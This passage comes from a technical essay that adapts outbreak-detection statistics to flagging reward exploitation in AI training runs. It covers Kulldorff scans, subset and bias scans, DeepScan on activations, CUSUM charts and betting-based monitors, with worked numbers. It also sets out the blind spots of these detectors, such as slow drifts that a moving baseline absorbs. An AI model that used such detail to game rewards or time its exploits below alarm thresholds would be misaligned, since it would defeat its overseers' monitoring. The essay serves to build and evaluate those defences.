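Statisticians disagree about how to adjust for repeated searches. According to Allévius and Höhle, Kulldorff suggested adding simulated scores from recent searches to the comparison. Correa and colleagues replied that the significance level of one search has no fixed relation to the average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm. Kulldorff and Kleinman attributed much of this criticism to misunderstandings, and Tango then argued that both sides were wrong. An analyst of a training run can avoid some of the dispute by running the complete procedure on stretches without exploitation and counting the alarms, treating consecutive alarms for the same cluster as one.

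### The goblins as a numerical example

OpenAI gave no counts for the goblins, only the Nerdy personality's shares: 2.5% of responses and two thirds of the mentions. Suppose there were only 12 mentions, 8 of them in Nerdy responses. Nerdy's expected number is 2.5% of 12, or 0.3, and the score is

$$8 \ln\frac{8}{0.3} + 4 \ln\frac{4}{11.7} = 26.3 - 4.3 = 22.0$$

By the bound above, the chance of such a score in a category chosen beforehand is less than one in three billion, and twelve mentions would be plenty.

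However, OpenAI chose both the category and the word only after people had noticed the goblins. If an analyst had searched 500,000 clusters for this one word, the probability of finding a result this strong by chance would still be at most about 1 in 7,000. Searching for each of 50,000 words as well would raise the number of candidates to 25 billion, and the bound could no longer rule out chance. A larger sample would fix this, since 1,200 mentions in the same proportions would score 2,197.

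The mentions may also be dependent, since a model that has called one bug a goblin may well do so again in the same conversation. If each conversation that mentioned goblins did so four times, the 12 mentions would be three separate events, two of them in Nerdy, and the score would fall to 5.5. Counting each conversation once would remove this source of error.

The high score also depends on comparing Nerdy with the other responses. Kulldorff's score is low if the expected count is based on Nerdy's earlier share of mentions instead. Suppose Nerdy had 80 mentions in an earlier period and everything else had 40, and that these later rose to 168 and 76. Nerdy's mentions grew 2.1-fold and the others 1.9-fold. Nerdy had two thirds of the earlier mentions, so we would expect it to have 162.7 of the later 244. Its actual 168 gives a score of only 0.3, so there would be no sign of a local outbreak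 even though mentions had roughly doubled everywhere.

### Expectation-based scans

The doubling disappears because Kulldorff's score adjusts the expected counts to match the current total. Expectation-based scans leave out this adjustment and compare each cluster directly with its forecast. If a cluster has $c$ cases and a forecast of $b$, the Poisson version of the score is

$$c \ln\frac{c}{b} + b - c$$

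when $c$ exceeds $b$, and 0 otherwise. In the goblin example, Nerdy scores 36.6 and all responses together score 49.2. The scan would raise an alarm, correctly, but would report the whole model as the affected cluster.

The two scores compare as follows in the example of the faulty judge.

| Candidate cluster | Forecast | Cases | Kulldorff's score | Expectation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
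| Any one topic | 20 | 26 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All prompts | 200 | 260 | 0 | 8.2 |
| All prompts with the faulty judge | 20 | 80 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| Hard prompts with the faulty judge | 10 | 70 | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Both methods choose the hard prompts with the faulty judge, but they differ when flags rise across all prompts. If a new version of the monitor flagged 30% more rollouts everywhere, the expectation-based score for all prompts would again be 8.2, even with no new exploit, while Kulldorff's would stay at 0. The expectation-based scan is therefore better if the analyst trusts the forecast, and Kulldorff's is safer if the monitor or the general difficulty of the prompts may have shifted. An analyst who relies on Kulldorff's score also needs a separate chart of the total number of flags.

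A Gaussian version allows the counts to vary more than Poisson counts do. For a single group of prompts, its score is half the square of the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the forecast. With the correlation between rollouts assumed earlier, the score for the hard prompts with the faulty judge falls from 76 to about 33. But Allévius and Höhle warn that a Gaussian approximation is likely to be inaccurate for counts below 5 to 10, and new exploits will often have counts that low.

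### The permutation scan and its trial in New York

Forecasts require knowing how many cases a place should normally have. In New York, nobody knew how many people each emergency department served. The space-time permutation scan of Kulldorff and colleagues avoids this problem by using only the cases. The expected number for a place on a given day is

$$e_{zd} = \frac{(\text{all cases in place } z) \times (\text{all cases on day } d)}{C}$$

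with both totals taken from the period under study. A zip code with 10% of the month's cases should have 10% of today's. Shuffling the dates among the cases for the significance test keeps the total for each place and each day.

The permutation scan is useful for narrow monitor rules. Suppose a rule for one specific trick has flagged 300 rollouts in 30 steps, including 10 in the latest step. Of those 10, 5 come from an environment where the rule had never flagged anything before. A forecast from that environment's own past would be zero, which would make the score infinite after a single flag. The permutation scan expects 5 × 10/300 = 0.17 cases and gives a score of 12.2.

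The scan assumes that each place's share of the cases stays constant when nothing is wrong. A change in the prompt mix violates this assumption. If an environment goes from 5% to 20% of the prompts, its share of the flags rises too, and the scan will report a cluster. Analysts in New York had a similar problem with weekly routines, so they shuffled Mondays only with Mondays, Tuesdays only with Tuesdays, and so on. To account for changes in the prompt mix, an analyst could shuffle only within each stage of a curriculum.

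But a training log records how many rollouts each environment had, and Kulldorff and colleagues expect the ordinary Poisson scan to do better when the population data are excellent. The ordinary scan is therefore the natural choice for most prompt clusters.

In the New York trial, the researchers replayed records of diarrhea visits from November 15, 2001 to November 14, 2002, at 38 hospitals that handled about 75% of the city's emergency visits. Each day's search used only data from that day and the 29 days before it. The researchers recorded every signal with a recurrence interval of at least a year, so they expected about one false signal each from the search by home address and the search by hospital.

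The February cluster described earlier was the strongest of the eight signals, and laboratory tests linked the citywide rise that followed it to rotavirus. Two weaker signals, on February 26 and March 7, came at the peak of the same outbreak, too late to serve as a warning. Signals on November 1 and 2, 2002, at the same three hospitals, came just before a norovirus outbreak. A signal on November 21, 2001, came shortly after another norovirus outbreak began. The signal on January 11 came from one hospital in Queens, which had ten cases when 2.3 were expected. Most of the patients were infants, but the researchers could not connect them to any known outbreak, and it was too late to investigate.

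Kulldorff and colleagues conclude that at most two signals were false alarms. This is encouraging but probably somewhat generous to the scan, because they counted a signal as real if it was close in time to a citywide outbreak. The year had several citywide outbreaks, some lasting about six weeks, so a chance signal could easily have fallen near one. The scan also missed several outbreaks in institutions, including one in which the sick schoolchildren had gone to a hospital that didn't send in data.

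The method is now also used on more specific data. New York applies it daily to 35 diseases that doctors and laboratories must report, according to SaTScan's *Related software*.

When Kulldorff and colleagues first tried the scan, it produced several highly significant signals caused by missing hospital data. This failure would be easy to repeat in a training run. If the scorer for one large environment crashed for a few steps, every other environment's share of the flags would rise.

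They also ran the ordinary Poisson scan with the count from seven days earlier as the expected count. This produced at least one "significant" outbreak on all 365 days, because the scan treated a noisy count as an exact forecast. Using each prompt's flags from the previous pass through the data as its baseline would be the same mistake. The previous pass is useful for checking a suspicious prompt, but a forecast needs an average over many prompts or steps.

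### Choosing a scan for each kind of prompt cluster

The scans so far differ in where the expected counts come from. The analyst also has to choose which sets of prompts to search, which depends on how the prompts are grouped. The numbers below are for the hypothetical run in the previous section.

| Grouping of prompts | Suitable scan | Candidate clusters, before time windows |
|---|---|---|
| Single environments or graders | Ordinary scan over a list | 46 |
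| Hierarchy of task types | Tree-based scan | 280 |
| Neighborhoods in an embedding | Circular or flexible scan | 500,000 for circles alone |
| Any set of environments | Subset scan | About a trillion |
| Combinations of recorded attributes | Subset scan over attributes | 41,012 |

An ordinary scan over a list needs no notion of distance. The analyst scores each environment and each grader and simulates as usual.

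A tree-based scan treats each branch, together with everything below it, as a candidate cluster. SaTScan's website lists a separate program for this, TreeScan. Suppose the run has 250 specific task types with four expected flags each, and an exploit adds three flags to each of the ten types on one mid-level branch. Each affected type has 7 flags and scores 0.8. The mid-level branch has 70 flags and scores 8.7, just above the threshold of 8.6 that the bound gives for 280 candidates. The broad branch above it also includes forty unaffected types and scores 1.7, so a search of only specific types or only broad branches would have missed the exploit.

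**Flexible shapes.** Circles are the simplest candidates in an embedding, but affected prompts may form a long or irregular strip. The scan of Takahashi and colleagues tests all connected groups of regions among the 20 nearest to each starting point. On August 12, 2005, it found a cluster of respiratory illness in 12 Massachusetts zip codes, with 42 cases compared with an expected 12.5. A circular scan of the same data found a cluster of 18 zip codes, with 51 cases compared with an expected 20.0. Eleven zip codes were in both clusters, so the circle probably included some unaffected zip codes in order to cover the affected ones.

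The flexible scan's cluster changed slightly from day to day, while the circular scan kept reporting the same one. These changes could make it harder to decide which prompts to withdraw. The flexible scan also becomes impractically slow with more than about 30 neighbors once there are 200 or more regions, according to Allévius and Höhle. It also needs to know which regions share a border, and prompts don't have borders. An analyst would have to define which prompts are adjacent, for example by linking each prompt to its five nearest neighbors in the embedding, and the result would depend on that choice.

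### Searching a trillion subsets

If an outbreak affects a dozen of the 40 environments because they share an old container image that nobody recorded, the affected set could be any of about a trillion. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that the analyst can find the highest-scoring set by scoring only 40 of them. The analyst sorts the environments from highest to lowest ratio of cases to baseline, then scores the top one, the top two, and so on up to all 40. Neill calls this the linear-time subset scanning property because the number of sets to score grows in proportion to the number of environments.

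The proof starts by assuming that the best set breaks the order, meaning that it includes an environment L with a low ratio and leaves out another, H, with a higher one. We can either remove L from this set or add H to it. If both environments have a baseline of 10, with 11 cases in L and 14 in H, the midpoint between the two altered sets has the same baseline as the original set and 1.5 more cases. More cases on the same baseline mean a higher score, so the midpoint scores above the original.

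The score is also convex, so its value at a midpoint can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. At least one of the altered sets must therefore score higher than the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original was best. If the baselines differ, a weighted average replaces the midpoint. Kulldorff's score and the expectation-based scores are all convex and rise with the count, as the argument requires.

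Suppose each of the 40 environments has a baseline of 10 cases, and the twelve with the old image have 16 cases each. Individually, each of the twelve has an expectation-based score of 1.5, too low for anyone to notice, but together they score 18.2.

The larger search also produces higher scores by chance. Even with no outbreak, some environments will be above their baselines, and the search will group exactly those together. By a rough calculation that assumes independent counts, the best set would typically score about 8 by chance. A single environment that jumped from 10 cases to 25 would score 7.9, which is above the threshold of 6.8 for the list of 46 but would not stand out among a trillion sets. Subset scanning is therefore best for exploits that affect several environments with no recorded connection, and it should supplement the ordinary scan, not replace it.

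### Bias scan and combinations of attributes

Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used subset scanning to find groups of people for whom a classifier's predictions were wrong. Their method is among the closest published uses of these scans to what an analyst of reward exploitation would need. It compares each person's predicted probability with a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst would likewise compare each rollout's normal probability of being flagged with whether the monitor flagged it.

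A candidate group can include several values of each attribute, such as Python or Rust tasks of medium or high difficulty. The hypothetical run's four attributes then give 63 × 31 × 7 × 3 − 1 = 41,012 groups instead of the earlier 503, since the 6 graders alone form 63 possible non-empty sets.

The search holds all but one attribute fixed, sorts that attribute's values, and finds the best set of them, as in the search over environments. It then moves to the next attribute and continues until the score stops rising. Each step is exact, but the final group may not be the best overall.

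The score assumes that the odds of the outcome in the group are $q$ times the predicted odds:

$$\max_q \left[ \ln(q) \sum_{i} y_i - \sum_{i} \ln(1 - p_i + q p_i) \right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the monitor flags rollout $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If 100 rollouts each have a predicted probability of 5% and the monitor flags 15, the best value of $q$ is 3.35 and the score is 7.0. Because each rollout has its own $p_i$, the analyst can account for the difficulty of each prompt. To test the best group, a program simulates outcomes from the predicted probabilities and repeats the search on them.

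Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS, a system that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,172 people. They first fitted a simple model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS rating. The model predicted that 60% of defendants with more than five earlier offenses would reoffend, but 72% did. For defendants with no earlier offenses, it predicted 38%, but 29% reoffended. After correcting the model for earlier offenses, they ran the scan again and found that 60% of men under 25 reoffended, compared with a predicted 50%. The scan also found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanors, of whom 21% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. Repeating the scan this way would also be useful in a training run where one large exploit makes a smaller one hard to find. The analyst would adjust the normal rates to include the known exploit and search again.

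The group of women included only those with COMPAS ratings of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and it is hard to think of a reason why those ratings should belong together. A search that can combine ratings this freely will often add values that were high by chance. Zhang and Neill reduced this problem by penalizing complicated groups. For the young men, the penalty cut the number of attributes from four to two and lowered the score only from 28.6 to 24.5.

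They also repeated the exercise on several datasets, holding back half of the data. The groups they found had errors in the same direction in the held-back half, but the errors were smaller. An analyst should also expect the exploit rate in a reported cluster to fall when new rollouts come in, even if the outbreak is real.

### Scanning a model's activations

A scan can also search a neural network's activations, which are the numbers that its internal units, or nodes, produce while it processes an input. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to detect artificial images. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) applied the method, called DeepScan, to language models.

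DeepScan needs a set of normal texts but no examples of what it is supposed to find. For each new text and each node, a program calculates how extreme the activation is compared with the normal texts, as a $p$-value. If nothing is unusual, 5% of these values should be below 0.05. The scan searches for a set of texts and a set of nodes that together have too many low values. For $N$ values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below a level $\alpha$, the score is

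$$\frac{|N_\alpha - N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

Ten texts and 50 nodes give 500 p-values, and about 25 should fall below 0.05 by chance. If 60 do, the score is 7.2. The search alternates between choosing the best texts for the current nodes and choosing the best nodes for the current texts. It sorts the candidates at each step so that it doesn't have to try every subset.

Rateike and colleagues tested the scan on 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false. Applied to one layer of the language model OPT, one version of the scan found about 60% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it selected were false. A classifier trained on 1,739 other false statements found 74%, but only 33% of its selections were false. The scan did well for a method that had seen no false statements, but its results depended heavily on the settings. When another version was applied to the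 same layer, only 16% of its selections were false. With the older model BERT, between 7% and 11% of the selections were false, no better than choosing at random.

DeepScan finds groups of texts that produce similar activations in the model, so in a training run it would find clusters of similar behavior rather than clusters of prompts. Rateike and colleagues also tested it on finished models, for which the normal texts remained a valid reference. During training, every update shifts the activations, so rollouts from step 500 could look abnormal compared with a reference from step 100 simply because the model had improved. Running both sets of texts through the same saved checkpoint would remove the difference in weights, but not the ordinary changes in what the model writes.

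## CUSUM: detecting a rise as it happens

A scan over windows of one to seven steps uses no data older than seven steps, so its score for a small, lasting rise soon levels off. A CUSUM adds up evidence for as long as the rise continues and stores only one number per category. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 to check the quality of factory output.

### Deriving the running sum

Let $x_t$ be the number of cases in a category at step $t$. The analyst specifies two distributions for this number: $f_0$ gives the probability of each count at the normal rate, and $f_1$ gives it at the raised rate that the chart should detect. The evidence from one step is the log-likelihood ratio, $\ln(f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t))$. It is positive if the count is more probable at the raised rate and negative if it is more probable at the normal one. For Poisson counts with a normal mean of $\lambda_0$ and a raised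 mean of $\lambda_1$,

$$\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = x\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$$

Suppose a category normally has 1 case per step and the analyst wants to detect a rise to 2. A step with $x$ cases then contributes $x \ln 2 - 1$ to the evidence, which is −1 for no cases, −0.31 for one, 0.39 for two and 1.08 for three. The average contribution is ln 2 − 1 = −0.31 at the normal rate and 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.39 after the rise. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for any two different distributions, the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it.

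A plain running total would therefore drift downward and then turn upward, but it would be useless as an alarm. After 1,000 quiet steps it would stand near −307, and the raised rate would have to last almost 800 steps just to bring it back to zero. The CUSUM avoids this by never going below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

It starts at $S_0 = 0$ and triggers an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

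Because of the reset, $S_t$ equals the largest total of evidence over any run of steps ending at $t$, or zero if all those totals are negative. A CUSUM therefore scans every time window that ends at the current step. The last step at which the sum was zero is the best estimate of when the rise began, which would help an analyst choose a checkpoint to return to.

A small rise accumulates in the sum if it lasts. In 18 steps with 36 cases, the sum gains 36 ln 2 − 18 = 6.95, even if no single step has more than two cases. A Shewhart chart, the obvious alternative, triggers an alarm when one step's count reaches a fixed limit. If the normal rate is one case per step, that limit has to be six to keep false alarms below one per 1,000 steps. A count that high occurs about once in 60 steps after the rate rises to 2 and about once in three after it rises to 5, so a Shewhart chart is adequate for large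 jumps but slow to detect small ones. *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks* (Unkel, Farrington and colleagues, 2011) describes the same pattern in disease surveillance, where such charts are effective for large new outbreaks and less so for gradual ones.

### False alarms and delay

The threshold $b$ has to be high enough to make false alarms rare. Each time the sum leaves zero, it either falls back to zero or reaches $b$. If nothing has changed, the probability that it reaches $b$ first is at most $e^{-b}$, so a false alarm takes at least $e^b$ departures from zero on average. Each departure lasts at least one step, so the average run length, which is the mean number of steps until a false alarm, is also at least $e^b$.

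After the rise, the sum gains an average amount $I$ at each step, so the detection delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{I}$$

$I$ is the Kullback–Leibler information, which is 0.386 in the example. For an average run length of at least 1,000 steps, $b$ must be ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the delay is about 18 steps.

If the analyst runs 200 charts, one per category, and still accepts only one false alarm per 1,000 steps from all of them together, each chart needs an average run length of 200,000 steps, so $b$ is 12.2. The delay for a doubling in one category grows to about 32 steps. This is less than twice the delay with a single chart, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of charts.

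| Rise from 1 case per step to | Information per step | Delay in steps, one chart (b = 6.9) | Delay in steps, 200 charts (b = 12.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.108 | 64 | 113 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Each row assumes that the analyst tuned the chart to that exact rise. No other method could then do much better on the same counts. This is a classical result, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition behind it. A rule that allows one false alarm per $\gamma$ observations must accumulate $\ln \gamma$ of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation adds only $I$ on average. The result is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so the shortest delays in the table are rough.

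If the average run length were exactly 1,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 steps would be about 63%, because run lengths are approximately exponentially distributed. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average run length of about 19,500 steps. This means raising $b$ to 9.9, which increases the delay in detecting a doubling to about 26 steps.

These figures also depend on the cases being independent, but rollouts of the same prompt are correlated. If one prompt produces a dozen flags in a step, the sum gains 12 ln 2 − 1 = 7.3 and passes the threshold of 6.9 immediately. A simple precaution is to count flagged prompts instead of flagged rollouts. The analyst can also replace the Poisson distributions with ones that allow for the correlation, since the derivation works for any $f_0$ and $f_1$.

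### Which rise to look for

The analyst has to choose $f_1$ without knowing how large the outbreak will be, so it is safer to tune the chart to the smallest rise worth investigating. If a chart is tuned to a rise from 1 to 2 cases per step, its sum grows on average whenever the true rate is above 1/ln 2, or 1.44. If the rate jumps to 5, this chart takes about 5 steps to detect it at the threshold for 200 charts, compared with 3 for a chart tuned to 5. Tuning the chart too high is a much worse mistake than tuning it too low. The sum of a chart tuned to 5 grows on average only above 2.49 cases per step, so it drifts downward during a lasting rise to 2, and the chart would rarely detect that rise.

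Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid choosing a single value for the size of the rise. The generalized likelihood ratio method recalculates at each step which rise best fits the data, and the mixture method averages the likelihood over many possible rises. Neither can usually be computed as a simple running sum, so the program has to go back over past counts, often only those in a recent window to save time. For most prompt categories, two charts would probably be enough, one tuned to a doubling and the other to a fivefold rise. Running twice as many charts raises $b$ by ln 2 = 0.69, which adds less than two steps to the delay in detecting a doubling.

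### One chart per category, or one for everything

With 200 categories averaging 1 case each per step, the expected total is 200. If one category's rate doubles, the expected total rises to 201, and a CUSUM chart on the total would take around 2,800 steps to detect the change, compared with 32 for a chart on that category alone. But if every category rises by 10%, the expected total rises to 220. The chart on the total detects this in about seven steps, while 200 category charts tuned to a doubling would hardly respond. Running both kinds is easy because adding one chart to 200 barely changes the threshold.

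Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, ran 287 charts at once, one for each census tract in a study of lower respiratory infections around Boston. Many tracts averaged about 0.1 cases a day. They wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 303 days, which required an average run length of about 1.7 million days for each chart. Even at that level, four cases in six days triggered an alarm in a tract whose sum had been rising slowly for months.

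Fifty-eight tracts had at least one alarm. The researchers then gave each tract a second chart that also counted cases in the adjacent tracts, and 173 tracts had alarms. Cases across the whole region had risen from 33.4 to 36.8 a day, so the rise was widespread, and the larger counts made it easier to detect. Because these neighborhood charts overlap, correcting for 287 separate charts is too strict. In simulations, they were equivalent to about half as many independent charts. Correcting for that smaller number added only ten tracts and didn't change the day or place of the first alarm. A small effect is expected because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of charts.

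An analyst could also give each of the 503 groups of prompts defined by recorded attributes its own chart, with $b$ = 13.1. If ten categories in one group double together, from a combined 10 cases to 20, the group's chart gains 3.86 per step and raises an alarm in three or four steps.

### Outbreaks that match no listed group

If the affected categories don't form a group on the list, the analyst can combine the categories' separate charts. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, compared ways to do this in a simulation of 100 data streams, where each affected stream rose by one standard deviation. They set every method's threshold to give one false alarm per 5,000 steps on average, then measured how many steps each method took to detect the rise.

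| Streams affected | Largest single chart | Sum of all charts | Sum of the ten largest | Sum of the excesses over 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 34.1 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Taking the largest chart is the same as triggering an alarm whenever any one chart passes its threshold. This was the fastest method for detecting an outbreak in one stream and the slowest for an outbreak in all 100. Summing all the charts was quick to detect an outbreak in all 100 streams but slow when only one changed, because that stream's evidence had to stand out against the ordinary fluctuations of the other 99.

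Summing the ten largest chart values amounts to a search over subsets, because the result is the highest total that any ten of the 100 charts could give. As in subset scanning, sorting finds the best set without trying all 17 trillion or so possibilities. This sum was the fastest of the four to detect a change when exactly ten streams changed.

The method in the last column ignores every chart below 4.6 and adds up the amounts by which the others exceed 4.6. It was at most 2.4 steps slower than the best method in each of these rows, so it is a sensible default when you can't guess how many categories an exploit will affect. A sum of charts also doesn't require all the affected streams to change at once. This would suit an exploit that spreads, because the first category keeps its accumulated evidence while others join it.

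The simulation can also be used to check the formulas. For a rise of one standard deviation, $I$ = 0.5. With the largest-chart method's threshold of 11.27, the predicted delay for one affected stream is 22.5 steps, and the simulated delay was 23.3. The bound on the average run length gives a threshold of 13.1, which is higher than necessary, so thresholds set by simulation give somewhat faster alarms.

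But the 100 streams were independent, whereas all prompt categories in a training run share one model and often one monitor. If a new version of the monitor slightly raised the flag rate in every category, the sum of all charts would react most strongly. An alarm from that sum is therefore weaker evidence of an exploit than an alarm from a single category.

### Accumulating the results of a scan

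A CUSUM can also take its input from another detection method. Allévius and Höhle describe a proposal by Crosier to compute one number at each time for how unusual all the counts are together, and then apply a CUSUM to that number. Rogerson did something similar with a statistic for spatial clustering. For a scan, the corresponding sum would be

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_t - k)$$

where $M_t$ is the highest score among all candidate clusters at step $t$, and $k$ is the normal average of that highest score plus a small allowance. If chance usually gives a highest score of about 4 and a weak outbreak raises it to 5.5 at every step, no single scan would look remarkable, but with $k$ = 4.5 the sum would gain 1 per step.

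This approach is useful when there are too many candidate clusters to chart separately, as in a subset scan. But the highest score may come from a different cluster at each step, so the sum can grow even if no single cluster has a lasting excess. After an alarm, the analyst would have to check whether the same prompts kept appearing in the highest-scoring cluster.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a scan or a CUSUM is better for surveillance. *Spatio-Temporal Disease Surveillance* (2013) cites criticism by Woodall, Han and their colleagues that the space-time scan is less efficient than the CUSUM at detecting outbreaks. According to Allévius and Höhle, Tango objected to judging scans by average run length alone, because that measure ignores how well a method locates an outbreak. Location matters a great deal in a training run because it tells the analyst which environment to repair.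 Separate CUSUM charts for a fixed list of clusters provide both efficient detection and location, and for such a list the two methods differ little.

### The objection that training has no normal state

So far we have assumed that the normal rate is known and constant, which is rarely true in training. An engineer can return a factory machine to its correct setting, but a model in training is supposed to keep changing, so a chart might show only that training is working.

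In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for sequential monitoring despite such difficulties. Xie proposes scoring each interaction with a deployed model, for example for reliability or safety, and triggering an alarm when a statistic computed from the scores passes a threshold. Since prompts and answers depend on what came before, the chart should look for a change in the distribution of the next score given the past. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article is a discussion piece about deployment and has no experiments, so it doesn't show that such alarms would work in training. Xie does acknowledge that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that learn.

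**Adjusted baselines.** The analyst can build the predictable part of the change into the chart. If $\lambda_{0,t}$ is the expected count at step $t$, given the prompts in that step, a chart for a doubling adds $x_t \ln 2 - \lambda_{0,t}$. In the earlier example, a shift to harder prompts raised the expected count from 2 to 4. A step with four flags would add 0.77 under the old baseline, and the sum would climb until it triggered a false alarm. Under the new baseline, the same step adds −1.23. The bound on false alarms still holds if the expected counts are right.

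Rogerson and Yamada similarly adjusted their charts for month, weekend and long-term trend. They warn that a poor model of expected counts tends to make the sum rise by itself. Good adjustment does help in simulations, however. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* applied a CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicted each day's count, and compared it with three methods from EARS, a widely used system that compares each day's count with a short recent baseline. The CUSUM did significantly better in every scenario, with and without seasonal cycles.

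**Allowing for a range of normal rates.** An analyst who doesn't know the exact normal rate may still be able to put an upper bound on it. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) derives the shortest possible delay when the normal state could be any member of a family of distributions. The formula is the same as before, except that $I$ now measures the information against whichever normal distribution is hardest to tell apart from the raised one. The paper proves that a detector can reach this limit when the observations are bounded and the change to be detected is in their mean, which would fit the share of rollouts that a monitor flags.

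This uncertainty can delay detection considerably. Suppose the normal rate could drift anywhere up to 1.3 cases per step. The information in a rise to 2 is then 2 ln(2/1.3) − 0.7 = 0.16 instead of 0.386, and the delay for one chart grows from 18 steps to 43. A more precise estimate of the normal rate can therefore save more time than an improved detector.

**Control charts for agents that learn.** A third option is to update the baseline as the system changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another's replies. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. With the chart's limits fixed from steps 100–300, ordinary learning caused repeated alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them.

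However, the moving baseline absorbs any lasting shift. Once all 200 steps in the window come from after the shift, the new behavior counts as normal and the chart can no longer detect it. Helm and colleagues used Shewhart charts, but they point out that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same problem. They also show that such a chart can miss a sufficiently slow change entirely, and conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow change.

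Whether the chart detects a sudden rise depends on the length of the baseline window. In the earlier example of a rise from 1 to 2, suppose the chart looks for a doubling of its current baseline. If the baseline is the average of the last 20 steps, it climbs so quickly that the sum gains only about 1.5 on average before falling again, far short of the threshold of 6.9. With a window of 200 steps, the average sum reaches 6.9 after about 21 steps, and the 12.2 needed for 200 charts after about 44. The window should therefore be many times longer than the expected detection delay. The analyst can also exclude from the baseline all steps since the sum was last at zero, because those steps may be part of the rise.

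### Monitoring by betting

A CUSUM also requires someone to decide in advance what to count, which is hard when nobody has anticipated the exploit. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a monitor that changes what it looks for as data arrive. The method treats monitoring as a series of bets that the data have changed. Before each new observation, the monitor selects a feature predicted to be more common than before. The return on the bet is the feature's value in the new observation minus its average in a calibration set collected earlier. If nothing has changed, no choice of features yields a positive return on average.

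The program starts a new bet with 1 unit of wealth at every step and keeps the old ones running. The CUSUM version triggers an alarm when the largest wealth among these bets reaches a threshold. If the normal average of each feature is known exactly, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. The logarithm of the largest wealth corresponds to $S_t$, so the equivalent threshold for $S_t$ is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

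Suppose the monitor bets half its wealth on the word "goblin", which occurs in 1 of 30 calibration answers. An answer with the word multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1/30) = 1.48, and an answer without it by 0.98. If one answer in five now contains the word, the wealth passes 1,000 after about 106 answers. The monitor may choose the word after seeing earlier answers, as long as it bets only on later ones, because this avoids testing a cluster on the data that suggested it.

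Zhou and colleagues tested several such monitors. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, which soon included whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. Another test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known update of the scribe's model. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. The proposed questions also showed that clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary content after the update.

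This method is promising for detecting unnamed exploits, but it assumes that all observations before the change come from one stable distribution. A model in training keeps changing, so the monitor might learn to flag the model's ordinary progress.

Rare behavior also requires more calibration examples. The researchers found that 30 examples controlled false alarms well in their experiments, where the features they shifted were fairly common. But if 10% of answers normally have some feature, a calibration set of 30 will contain at most one such answer 18% of the time. In that case, a monitor that bet on this feature as above would gain wealth steadily without any change in behavior, and would typically trigger a false alarm within about 300 answers. Training logs can easily supply several hundred calibration rollouts, but the rollouts have to come from recent steps, before any exploit has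 begun.

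## Power: how small and how early an outbreak can be found

Power is the probability that a method detects an outbreak of a given size within a given time. It often depends more on where the extra cases fall than on how many there are. In a run with 100 prompt categories, 100 rollouts per category at each step, and a monitor that normally flags 1% of rollouts, we expect 1 case per category and 100 in total each step.

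If the flag rate in one category rises to 10%, the total goes from 100 to 109. That increase is less than one standard deviation, and chance alone produces a total that high in about one out of five steps. The category itself has 10 flagged cases instead of the expected 1, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Even with 100 categories, chance would produce such a count only about once in 100,000 steps.

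If the same nine extra cases are spread over ten categories, each averages 1.9 cases and none looks unusual, since a quarter of normal categories have two or more in any step. An analyst who grouped exactly those ten would see 19 cases against an expected 10, which has a probability of 0.007. But an analyst searching 503 groups of this size would find an equally large excess in three or four of them in an ordinary step. The affected group would need about 25 cases to stand out in a single step.

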